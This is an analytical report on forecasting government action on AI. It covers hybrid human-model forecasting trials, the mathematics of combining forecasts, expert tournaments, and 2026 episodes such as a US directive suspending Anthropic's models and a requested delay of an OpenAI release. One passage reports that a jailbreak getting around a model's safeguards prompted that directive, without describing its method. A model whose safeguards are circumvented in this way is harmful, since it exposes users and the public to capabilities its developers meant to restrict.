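The results varied by subject, as this selection shows:

| Subject | Questions | Model | Workers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict and protest, several possible ranges | 4 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Killings by Boko Haram | 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
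| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Conflict and protest, yes or no | 7 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Food prices | 3 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Financial data | 2 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| OPEC oil production | 5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

With so few questions on each subject, many of these differences could be chance. The two rows on conflict and protest are still worth comparing, because their data came from the same source but their results were opposite. The model easily beat both groups when the answers were ranges, but on yes-or-no questions it did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Beger and Ward suspect the fault lies in the step that converted the model's projections into probabilities. If they are right, the model lost on those questions because of a fixable flaw, and the result is weak evidence about whether anyone can calculate the risk of conflict.

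Differences in information may explain much of the rest. To forecast killings or hacking incidents, people had to build a series of totals from records of individual events, which takes some technical skill. On monthly figures, people could follow the news during the month, while the model got no new data until the next release. OPEC publishes its production figures in PDF reports that the system couldn't easily read, so the model used a less accurate source.

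The second trial ran from April to November 2019 and was much larger. In *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) report that 1,085 people forecast 398 questions about politics, disease, finance and science. About 45% of the questions had a matching series of past figures. All the forecasters came from Mechanical Turk, and each belonged to one of four groups. The researchers adjusted the scores in the table for difficulty, so that zero is about average and lower is better.

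| Group | What people saw | People | Average score | Cutoff for the best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question only | 538 | −0.02 | −0.49 |
| B | A chart of past data, where available | 190 | 0.05 | −0.47 |
| C | The chart and a model's forecast | 158 | 0.04 | −0.54 |
| D | Charts, several models and interactive tools | 199 | 0.00 | −0.51 |

Access to a model did not help the average person. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that it helped skilled forecasters, since group C had the best cutoff. But group C's scores were also the most spread out, which would improve that cutoff even if the models had made nobody more skilled. Group A also used a different platform, so the charts and models don't explain every difference between group A and the other groups.

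People may have ignored the model's forecasts even when they were accurate. In the first trial, Beger and Ward picked out ten questions on which the model was more accurate than every group of people. Its scores on those questions were 55% below the average for all groups (lower is better), but volunteers who had seen its forecasts scored 24% above that average.

In the researchers' main result, the best official hybrid method scored 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the best method using only group A, an improvement of about 10%. Besides including the models' forecasts, the hybrid method drew on about twice as many people, because it pooled all four groups, and used a better rule for combining forecasts. When Benjamin and colleagues reran the analysis, the better rule alone produced 31% of the improvement. Adding the people from groups B, C and D brought the total to 97%, and adding the models'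 forecasts supplied the last 3%.

The models may have contributed more than 3%, because many people in groups C and D had seen them before answering. On questions that the strongest model could answer, the pooled forecasts of people with access to models scored 6% better than those of people without access. Adding the model's forecasts to the pool afterward improved the score by another 2% to 3%. None of these separate effects was statistically significant.

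On 153 questions, the researchers could compare people directly with the simplest models. One of the best of these models averaged two standard methods of extending a trend. It beat the average human forecast but did slightly worse than the best weighted pool of human forecasts, partly because bad data caused a few extreme errors. More complicated models, including a neural network, did clearly worse than this simple average.

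The model and the pool also did well on different questions. The correlation between their scores was only 0.3, so each provided information the other lacked. Benjamin and colleagues found no type of question on which either consistently won. A classifier trained to predict when the model would beat the pool had an AUC of only 0.60, little better than guessing. The researchers could not have chosen reliably between the two in advance, which is a strong argument for using both.

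### Forecasts from 2022 that have come due

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared people with even simpler rules. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

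Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose accuracy put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. Yet individual participants failed to beat two rules that need no expertise, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both rules benefited from the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

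Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend. Mellers and colleagues cite research showing that averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, the random variation between people's answers. Meehl's formulas had a similar advantage.

The most striking errors were about AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

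| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence is much weaker.

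This kind of error can carry over into forecasts about governments. Suppose an analyst thinks a binding AI law has a 60% chance of passing if AI reaches some milestone and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If the milestone has a 9.7% chance of being reached, the overall probability of a law is about 10%. If it has a 24.6% chance, the probability is about 19%. Two analysts who agree about the politics could therefore give very different forecasts because they disagree about the technology.

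Good accuracy on these 38 questions is also not a reason to believe someone's long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk by 2100.

### When calculation fails

A shortage of comparable cases limits statistical models. In the first trial of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the model could answer fewer than a third of the questions. In the second, the team also built tools for questions without a data series, but Benjamin and colleagues say that these tools either covered very few questions or forecast poorly. The no-change forecast doesn't have this problem, because it needs only the current situation. An analyst without a statistical model can therefore start from the no-change forecast, and the 2022 tournament suggests that one person will find it hard to beat.

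Forecasting is harder for both experts and models when the rules have changed. A no-change forecast would have failed completely on the four AI outcomes, and the experts' knowledge clearly helped them there. But knowledge misled them about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50.

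In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but they were right about only one. When the world changes, judgment has an advantage over a model only if the forecaster can tell a real break from a hoped-for one. For AI policy, an expert who says "this time is different" should be able to name what has changed, such as a new legal power or a new majority in Congress.

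Reading the news probably helped people in the 2018 trial, given their results on food prices and financial data. It no longer gives people an advantage over machines, because language models can read the news too. Private information might still give them one, since an official who has seen a draft order knows something that no public dataset contains. But the workers in the 2019 trial had no special access to governments, so their results can't show how much such knowledge helps. The ACE comparison between intelligence analysts and volunteers doesn't settle that either.

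Mellers and her coauthors are therefore right that statistical models can't answer many political questions. The evidence that people beat a model when one is available is much weaker. They conclude that algorithms should assist people, and they describe several cases in which combining human judgment with a model worked better than using either alone. In one, researchers averaged a model's forecasts of catalog sales and coupon use with managers' forecasts, and the average beat both. The researchers thought that the model was too consistent and the managers too flexible.

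### The mathematics of combining two forecasts

An analyst can combine two forecasts by starting from one and moving part of the way toward the other. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value*, write this as:

h = g + λ(f − g)

Here g is the first forecast, f is the second, and h is the combined forecast. The weight λ (lambda) sets how far the analyst moves from g toward f. If g is 40%, f is 80% and λ is 0.25, the combined forecast is 50%. The analyst ignores the second forecast when λ is 0 and adopts it completely when λ is 1.

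The best value of λ depends on two quantities from past questions. One is the disagreement, d = f − g. The other is the first forecast's error, e = g − y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The combined forecast's error is e + λd, so its Brier score is:

average of (e + λd)² = average of e² + 2λ × average of (d × e) + λ² × average of d²

The first term is the Brier score of g alone. The other two terms form a U-shaped curve in λ, whose lowest point is at:

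λ = −(average of d × e) ÷ (average of d²)

At that point, the Brier score has fallen by:

(average of d × e)² ÷ (average of d²)

The table works through four invented questions.

| g | f | Outcome | d | e | d × e | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
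| | | | | **Average** | **−0.02** | **0.08** |

The best λ is 0.02 ÷ 0.08, or 0.25. It lowers the Brier score on these questions by 0.02² ÷ 0.08, or 0.005, from 0.205 for the first forecast to 0.200 for the combination. The second forecast improves the first even though it is clearly worse by itself, with a score of 0.245.

A negative average for d × e means that the second forecast tends to differ from the first in the direction of the truth. If the first forecast is too low, for example, the second tends to be higher. A second forecaster who copied the first and added random changes would disagree often, but the changes would not tend to correct the first forecaster's errors, so the average product and λ would both be about zero.

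The formula also shows that a forecast can be worse than another on its own and still improve it in combination. The second forecast's Brier score minus the first's equals (1 − 2λ) times the average of d², where λ is the best weight on the second forecast. The second forecast is better on its own only if this λ is above 0.5. If it is between 0 and 0.5, replacing the first forecast with the second would worsen the Brier score, but combining them with weight λ on the second would improve it.

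### Weaker models that improved stronger forecasts

Tiwari and colleagues asked four language models for probabilities on 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd or a statistical model. The language models did not see the existing forecasts and could not search for news. The best language model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Even so, combining the existing forecasts with those of all four models improved the score by 3.35%, with a margin of error from 1.8% to 4.9%.

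The existing forecasts had already been statistically corrected for calibration, so the gain from the language models does not include the benefit of that correction. The size of the gain depended on the source of the existing forecast.

| Source of the existing forecast | Questions | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, a prediction market | 1,904 | 0.6% |
| Manifold, a prediction market | 1,037 | 5.1% |
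| INFER, a forecasting crowd | 601 | 6.7% |
| Statistical model of conflict data | 72 | 3.8% |

The gain on Polymarket could be zero, and the figure for conflict is imprecise because it comes from so few questions. The models added most where few people took part. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, the language models had a combined weight of about 20%, compared with 3% in the quarter with the most. Prices in busy markets probably already reflect most of the information a language model could add, although other differences between the questions could also explain the pattern. A question about an obscure AI rule is more likely to have a thin market or a small crowd.

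The language models were also more useful when they answered independently. When the researchers showed them the existing forecast first, the potential gain from combining fell by about half.

The 3.35% gain is uncertain. The models made their forecasts after the events, and the researchers can't completely rule out that a model had seen an answer, although they used only questions dated at least 31 days after its training cutoff. In a separate test on 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar but its margin of error included zero. But the four models were small or old by late 2026 standards and had no access to news. The best AI systems now roughly match professional forecasters, so they should probably get more weight.

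### Choosing a rule for combining

A poor rule for combining forecasts can make the result less accurate than the best single forecast. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which one person and a machine each answer yes or no, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. They used data from six earlier studies, including 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In all six, the procedure was more accurate than a majority vote of three people but less accurate than the machine alone. On the competition questions, it also needed 28% fewer human answers than the majority vote.

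If each person is right 60% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the procedure is right 74% of the time. That is better than the 65% for three people voting, but worse than the machine alone. If each person is right 70% of the time and the machine 72%, the procedure is right 79% of the time, which beats both. A tie-breaking vote works best when the two sides are about equally good. The best λ adjusts for a gap in skill, and the combination can't score worse than either forecast alone on the questions used to calculate λ.

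Yes-or-no answers also discard information, since 51% and 99% both count as yes. Officials who must approve every decision may still prefer the tie-breaking procedure, because it guarantees that at least one person agrees with the result. For a probability forecast, they would do better to average the probabilities.

More elaborate methods of combining haven't clearly beaten simple ones. Tiwari and colleagues tried four flexible methods, and none was distinguishable in performance from their simpler weights. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) compared a weighted and sharpened average with two kinds of machine learning model on 303 questions from the Good Judgment Project, and the average was the most accurate. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the learning models, though, because they received the size of the gap between the average and each person's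 forecast, but not the gap's direction or the average itself.

The amount of sharpening also needs to suit the group. Mellers and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project got the best results by sharpening heavily when forecasters worked independently and less when they worked in teams. Teams of superforecasters needed no sharpening because they had already shared what they knew. The winning method in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition sharpened unusually little, especially early on.

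The main obstacle to using any of these weights for AI policy is the small number of resolved questions. A λ calculated from ten questions could easily be wrong by more than the gain expected from using it. Tiwari and colleagues address this by averaging each source's own weight with the weight for all sources combined. The source's own weight makes up n ÷ (n + 50) of that average, where n is the number of resolved questions from that source.

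An analyst could treat AI policy questions in the same way. Suppose the best λ for a language model is 0.1 on political questions in general and 0.4 on ten resolved questions about AI policy. The AI policy figure gets a weight of 10 ÷ 60, or one-sixth, which gives a combined λ of 0.15. If a panel then gives an executive order a 20% chance and the model gives it 60%, the combined forecast is 26%. If the best λ on AI policy questions were still 0.4 after 50 had resolved, the two figures would count equally, raising the combined λ to 0.25 and the forecast to 30%.

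## How forecasts of government action on AI have fared

Few forecasts about government action on AI have reached their deadlines, so analysts have little data from which to calculate weights. The most informative forecast so far comes from the ninth survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Two days after the survey closed, the US government did something very close to what the question described, though the question may not have resolved.

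### LEAP's forecast and the June directive

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave it a 50% chance by 2030.

If "by" a given year means by the start of that year, these figures imply a nearly constant chance of a restriction, about one in six per year or 1.5% a month. The median expert therefore thought one quite likely in the long run but had no special reason to expect it that summer.

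Panelists who expected early action pointed to Anthropic's decision in April to withhold its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. They took it as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. Those who expected later action thought that restraint by companies would replace government orders. They also argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it.

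The administration's plans seemed to support a late date. In May, President Trump pulled a draft executive order on advanced AI hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the time for government testing before release from 90 days to 30, as Just Security explained, and added a clause stating that it created no mandate. Anyone forecasting from the text alone would have thought a compulsory restriction less likely.

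On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic had no way to separate citizens from other users, so it turned both models off for everyone.

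The government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon had reportedly discovered it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic objected that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government before the launch, so officials had seen the model and had not stopped its release. Something that came to light afterward apparently changed their minds.

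### From an order to a request

The government next intervened before a model was released. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and launched a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

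About 20 partners had access, according to Quartz (2026). A testing center in the Commerce Department evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July after a 13-day delay.

Anthropic's customers regained access to Fable 5 after the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had built a system to detect and block the jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote to the company that it had also agreed to work with the government on future releases. Mythos 5 was still limited to a narrow group of American organizations on 9 July.

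The government later claimed a role in deciding who could use the most capable models early. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cited a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners in their early-access programs. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

In August the White House finished the testing framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. One person quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the framework "a pre-release cooperation mechanism". An unnamed source familiar with the discussions said it relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September, and in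 October Conner was still asking which models it covered.

Anthropic itself decided on the latest delay. On 30 November it postponed its next model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company said it could wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

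### Has the question resolved?

The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the June directive did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. It said it would monitor whether government action on GPT-5.6 met the criteria, but as far as public reports show, it had not announced a decision by early December 2026.

There is a reasonable case for yes, because OpenAI had planned a public launch, the government asked it to hold back, and the public got the model only after officials approved. The request came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's model offline. In an August article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the directive served as an implicit threat to every other developer.

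The case for answering no is simpler. OpenAI received a request, not an order, and no public evidence shows that refusing would have broken any law. The institute's explanation of why the June action failed refers to a directive that restricts a release. The better reading seems to be that the criteria require a binding act, in which case GPT-5.6 doesn't meet them. But an answer of no would have badly misled an official who wanted to know whether the government would hold up a model's launch.

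The table shows how small changes in wording would alter the answer for each episode.

| Act in the question | Fable 5, June | GPT-5.6, June–July | Anthropic's next model, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| A binding order stops a model's first public release | No | No | No |
| A binding order cuts off access to any model | Yes | No | No |
| A company delays a public release at a government's request | No | Yes | No |
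| A company delays a public release for any safety reason | No | Yes | Yes |

The words "on safety grounds" could also make a question hard to resolve. Transformer's commentary *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the directive had more to do with the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models than with fear of Fable 5, but nobody outside the government can settle that. Question writers can avoid the problem by asking about the reason officials give in public, as long as forecasters understand that it may not be the real one.

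Informal control could also leave the question unresolved for years. If companies now clear their models with officials before announcing a launch date, the US government could influence every major release and would rarely need to issue an order. Its growing informal power might even make a formal restriction less likely.

### What the near miss is worth

The table gives Brier scores for the median expert, treating each date as a separate yes-or-no question. A ruling on GPT-5.6 would greatly affect these scores.

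| Deadline | Forecast | Score if GPT-5.6 counts | Score if no restriction comes by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 2030 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2034 | 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Average | | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| No-change forecast | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The panel hedged, so its average is the same however "restricting" is interpreted. The no-change forecast would be either perfect or as bad as possible, depending on the interpretation, so the comparison depends too heavily on one ruling. The three rows also depend on the same event, which makes them closer to one test than three.

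An analyst can still learn from an event that doesn't count. Suppose that in early June an analyst thought the monthly chance of a government order against a leading model, before or after release, was equally likely to be 1% or 5%. An order in the first month is five times as probable at the higher rate, so it raises the probability of that rate from 50% to 83%. The chance of an order in the next 18 months rises from 38% to 53%. These starting rates are invented, but any analyst who thought both were possible should also have raised their estimate.

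The update should be smaller for LEAP's exact question, because the directive partly supports the panelists who expected a late date. They had said that governments tend to act on products already in use, as the first order did. They were also partly right about voluntary restraint, though OpenAI's restraint was barely voluntary.

The panelists who expected early action were right that models had become capable enough to alarm officials, but some expected the wrong government to act first. Those panelists named Article 93 of the EU's AI Act as the earliest plausible trigger. It lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, but that power took effect in August 2026, seven weeks after the US government had acted.

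Export control law gave American officials a power they could use immediately to take a chatbot away from the public, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. On paper, the EU was more likely to act first, because it had a law written to regulate AI and a published starting date, while a US order signed ten days before the directive disclaimed any mandate. Forecasters who consider only laws about AI will miss actions taken under other laws, so they should also list the older, broader powers that an alarmed official could use.

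### Questions that closed in 2025

The RAND Forecasting Initiative ran two questions on US policy in 2025, one on a federal AI law and one on export controls. The crowd gave the law about a 1% chance in early June and still gave it 1% in December, so its success didn't depend on forecasts made just before the question closed.

The second question was whether the US would introduce new or expanded export controls on advanced AI chips, cloud computing or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The crowd was much less sure about this one, giving it a 56% chance at the end of July, 10% on 5 December and 9% on 18 December. The low December forecasts suggest that the crowd had seen no controls that qualified, so the scores below assume that the question resolved no.

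A third forecast comes from Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), which asked whether the US would do so by the end of 2025. The question covered generative AI that customers use over the internet through an API, a connection between programs. In October 2025, its 93 participants put the probability at 1.9%. The deadline passed with no such restriction, but Washington took action of this kind the following June.

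| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast | Brier score | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI law before 2026 | June 2025 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0 |
| New export controls in 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 56% | 0.31 | 0 |
| New export controls in 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 9% | 0.008 | 0 |
| Limits on foreign access to APIs before 2026 | October 2025 | 1.9% | 0.0004 | 0 |

The no-change forecast scores best in every row because nothing changed. The only useful comparison in the table is between the two export control forecasts, and the later one was made with four and a half more months of news available.

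A fourth question might have gone the other way. In December 2024, a dozen forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* gave an 89% chance that the US would deny trained models to some foreign entities, 85% that it would deny them to up to 99 countries, and 10% that it would deny them to 100 or more. The next month, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it was scrapping the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

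The 89% forecast was good if a published rule counts even though nobody ever had to obey it. In that case, it scores 0.01 and the no-change forecast scores 1; otherwise, they score 0.79 and 0. The forecasters seem to have read the Biden administration's intentions correctly, but they couldn't be sure that its successor would keep the rule, and the question covered a whole year that included both administrations. The question writers could have asked separately whether the government would publish a rule and whether the rule would be in force on a given date.

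### Why deadlines favor cautious forecasters

The answer to most questions about whether a government will act by a certain date is no, so a forecaster who always gives low probabilities will have an excellent record until a government does act.

Suppose four forecasters answer 20 questions about AI laws. The first ten all resolve no, and one of the second ten resolves yes.

| Forecaster | Average score after ten questions | Average score after 20 |
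|---|---|---|
| Says 0% every time | 0 | 0.0500 |
| Says 1% every time | 0.0001 | 0.0491 |
| Says 5% every time | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| Says 40% for the law that passes and 10% for the rest | 0.0100 | 0.0275 |

The ranking after ten questions is the exact reverse of the ranking after 20. The forecaster who said 0% every time ranks first after ten questions, so anyone choosing an adviser then would pick that person. The fourth forecaster is the only one who can tell a serious bill from a hopeless one, but has the worst score until the first law passes.

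The passing of time also makes forecasts look better than they are. If the chance of an event is the same every day, the chance that it happens before a deadline shrinks as the deadline approaches, even if nobody learns anything new. The RAND crowd's 56% on export controls at the end of July implies a chance of about 0.5% a day. At that rate, the forecast should have been about 13% on 5 December and 7% on 18 December. The actual forecasts were 10% and 9%, so the shrinking time left can explain nearly all of the fall. The crowd's improving score therefore isn't evidence that it followed the news closely, though it may have.

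A tournament that averages scores over every day a question is open rewards people who remember to lower their forecasts each week as the deadline approaches. Organizers can reduce this effect by comparing forecasts made on the same date, well before the deadline, and by adding a simple benchmark forecast that falls over time.

Deadlines can also hide how close an event was. The US directive came less than six months after the end of the Metaculus question on foreign access, and it barred foreign nationals everywhere from two models that Anthropic's customers used over the internet. With a deadline one year later, the question would probably have resolved yes. That doesn't make the 1.9% a bad forecast. At the same daily rate, it implies a chance of roughly 6% for the eight months that ended with the directive, so the directive in June would have been surprising but would not have proved the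 forecast wrong. Still, the nearly perfect score of 0.0004 reflects the choice of deadline as well as the forecasters' skill.

### Aschenbrenner, AI 2027 and other dated stories

Some of the best-known predictions about governments and AI are narratives without probabilities. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the US government would not leave the development of superhuman AI to startups. He expected the mood in Washington to turn grave around 2026 or 2027, and he expected the government to have some form of project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought companies might join the project through arrangements resembling defense contracts.

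The deadline for a government project has not passed yet. The prediction about Washington's mood fits the events of June 2026 well, but a few worried hearings in Congress would also have fitted it, so it deserves little credit. The closest thing to a step toward a government project is the discussion of public ownership. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was talking to the administration about a government stake, reportedly 5% according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. A minority stake would fall well short of the project Aschenbrenner described and of the takeover to which Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance before 2029.

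*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, is a more specific scenario. It follows a fictional company that leads the AI race.

| Date in *AI 2027* | Event in the story | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Defense Department expands its direct contracts with the leading company | OpenAI had signed a contract for classified systems by August 2026 |
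| February 2027 | After China steals a model, the White House tightens its control and sends in military and intelligence staff | Date not reached; officials already approve releases |
| October 2027 | After a leak, the government and the company set up a joint oversight committee | Date not reached |

The scenario correctly predicted that the Pentagon would become a larger customer, though existing interest in military AI made that fairly easy to foresee. It also correctly predicted that the White House would take more control on security grounds. But in the scenario the government grows closer to the leading company, while in 2026 the real government fought Anthropic in court over whether to label the company a supply chain risk and cut off access to its new models. Someone who planned around the scenario would not have prepared for an order that suddenly disabled a commercial product.

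Analysts could score stories like these by turning each step into a question with a probability and a deadline. They should not score the whole story as a single forecast, because even a well-reasoned story can be more likely than not to get at least one step wrong. If a story has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 33%.

An earlier story came from a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a pause in AI development. About 20 experts and forecasters took part, and on average five or six of them answered each forecasting question. In one group's story, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, and in 2026 terrorists use a similar model to blackmail politicians in several countries. The scandal leads the United States to seek a treaty banning very large training runs. China, at least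 five years behind, complies in return for access to computing power.

OpenAI did release GPT-5 in August 2025. The story was badly wrong that Chinese companies would be unable to match GPT-4, since they now build far better models. It was also wrong about what would prompt the US to act. Officials acted in June 2026 after seeing a way around one model's safeguards, without waiting for a disaster. A conditional forecasting question that began "if an AI system causes a catastrophe" would not have covered this trigger.

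### Too few cases to rank the methods

Each scored forecast came from a single crowd or panel, and no two forecasts answered the same question. We can't tell from RAND's 1% on an AI law and Metaculus' 1.9% on foreign access which group forecasts better, because one question may have been easier. None of the forecasts came from a statistical model, a bargaining model or a role-play, so there are no results here for those methods.

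Even a fair comparison of two methods would take a long time. Suppose both answer the same questions, one is better by an average of 0.02 on the Brier score, and the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.2. The gap would reach two standard errors only after about 400 independent questions. This section covers four closed questions, and the result of one depends on how a canceled rule is treated.

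Adding more questions about the same government would help less than adding the same number of unrelated questions, because their outcomes can depend on a single decision. If the White House changes its mind, that can settle a dozen questions at once, as it could have in June 2026 for questions about export controls, foreign access, model releases and licensing. A method that happened to predict that change would score well on all of them, but it could do badly under the next president, or in Brussels, where the Commission has to follow a published procedure.

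## Choosing a method for a question about AI policy

Few forecasts about government action on AI have resolved, so an analyst has to choose a method by how well it fits the question. Armstrong (2001) warns in *Selecting Forecasting Methods* that forecasters often pick a method because it is easy or because others use it. He and two colleagues found in a survey that 85% of practitioners used expert opinion to forecast competitors' actions and 7% used role-play, although 61% of the forecasting experts they asked favored role-play for that task.

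The most complete worked example for AI policy is the 2025 workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. At the workshop, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked a panel whether the US government will build the first AI that makes AI research ten times faster.

### Defining a government project

The organizers called this system AIR-10. It must speed up leading teams' search for better algorithms and model designs tenfold. In principle, researchers could test a candidate by giving some teams ten weeks without any post-2022 AI and other teams one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which teams produced them. Researchers might never run that test, so the fallback is a ruling by a panel of AI experts.

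A project counted as government-led only if it met two conditions. The government had to decide whether and when to start or stop developing the model, and it had to acquire the finished model so that it could deploy it as it saw fit. If the president got daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but let the company finish and release the model, the project would fail the second condition. A law that made companies hand over copies of militarily important models would fail the first. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic would not have counted either, since it restricted models that the company had built and kept.

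The panel had to assume that a US developer builds the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and it gave a 34% chance that the developer would be a US government project. An analyst who thinks the assumption has a 60% chance of being true can multiply 34% by 0.6 to get about a 20% chance that a US government project builds the first AIR-10 by that date. This forecast excludes government projects that start but lose to a company, so the chance that the US government starts one could be much higher.

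### Eleven people and three hours

The organizers listed 82 candidates, scored them on knowledge of government, knowledge of AI and forecasting record, and invited 26. Of the 11 who took part, six were professional forecasters and five were policy experts, whose past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public sector divisions of two AI companies.

Under the IDEA protocol, each panelist gave a central probability and a 90% interval, which the organizers defined as the range likely to contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. The panelists practiced by guessing the ranges in which particular Metaculus forecasts would fall. They saw the data on past technologies only after making their first estimates.

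The panel also split the overall probability among five routes.

| Route | Forecast | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more labs | 14% | It avoids picking a winner | Rival companies may not work well together |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% | The company gets money and some legal protection | The government has to pick a winner |
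| A government lab builds it from start to finish | 4% | The government could ban private research and hire the staff | Government labs are far behind in talent and computing power |
| A government lab takes over a company's project and finishes it | 4% | A sudden disaster could prompt quick action | The public and lobbyists would probably object |
| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% | A military rival could make a breakthrough | Companies are already trying to build it |

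The five forecasts add up to 34%. Splitting a question this way is a useful check on the panelists, because someone whose parts don't add up to the whole has misunderstood something. Seven of the 11 were exactly consistent, three were off by one point and one was off by eight.

The split also changes how an official should use the result, because the two most coercive routes, takeover and compulsion, account for only 7 of the 34 percentage points. An AI company worried about losing its project to the government should plan around that 7%. Two panelists pointed out that the consortium's 14% partly reflects how the category is defined, since it covers any combination of two or more labs.

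### Which past technologies count

Anderson-Samways and Delaney gathered 35 past US innovations and sorted them into five reference classes. An innovation could belong to more than one.

| Reference class | Why AIR-10 might belong | Share led by the government |
|---|---|---|
| Past AI breakthroughs | It comes from the same field | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | It would affect most industries | 40% |
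| Technologies with both helpful and harmful uses | It could do great good or harm | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering goals | It is very hard to build | 63% |
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | It may be extremely expensive | 78% |

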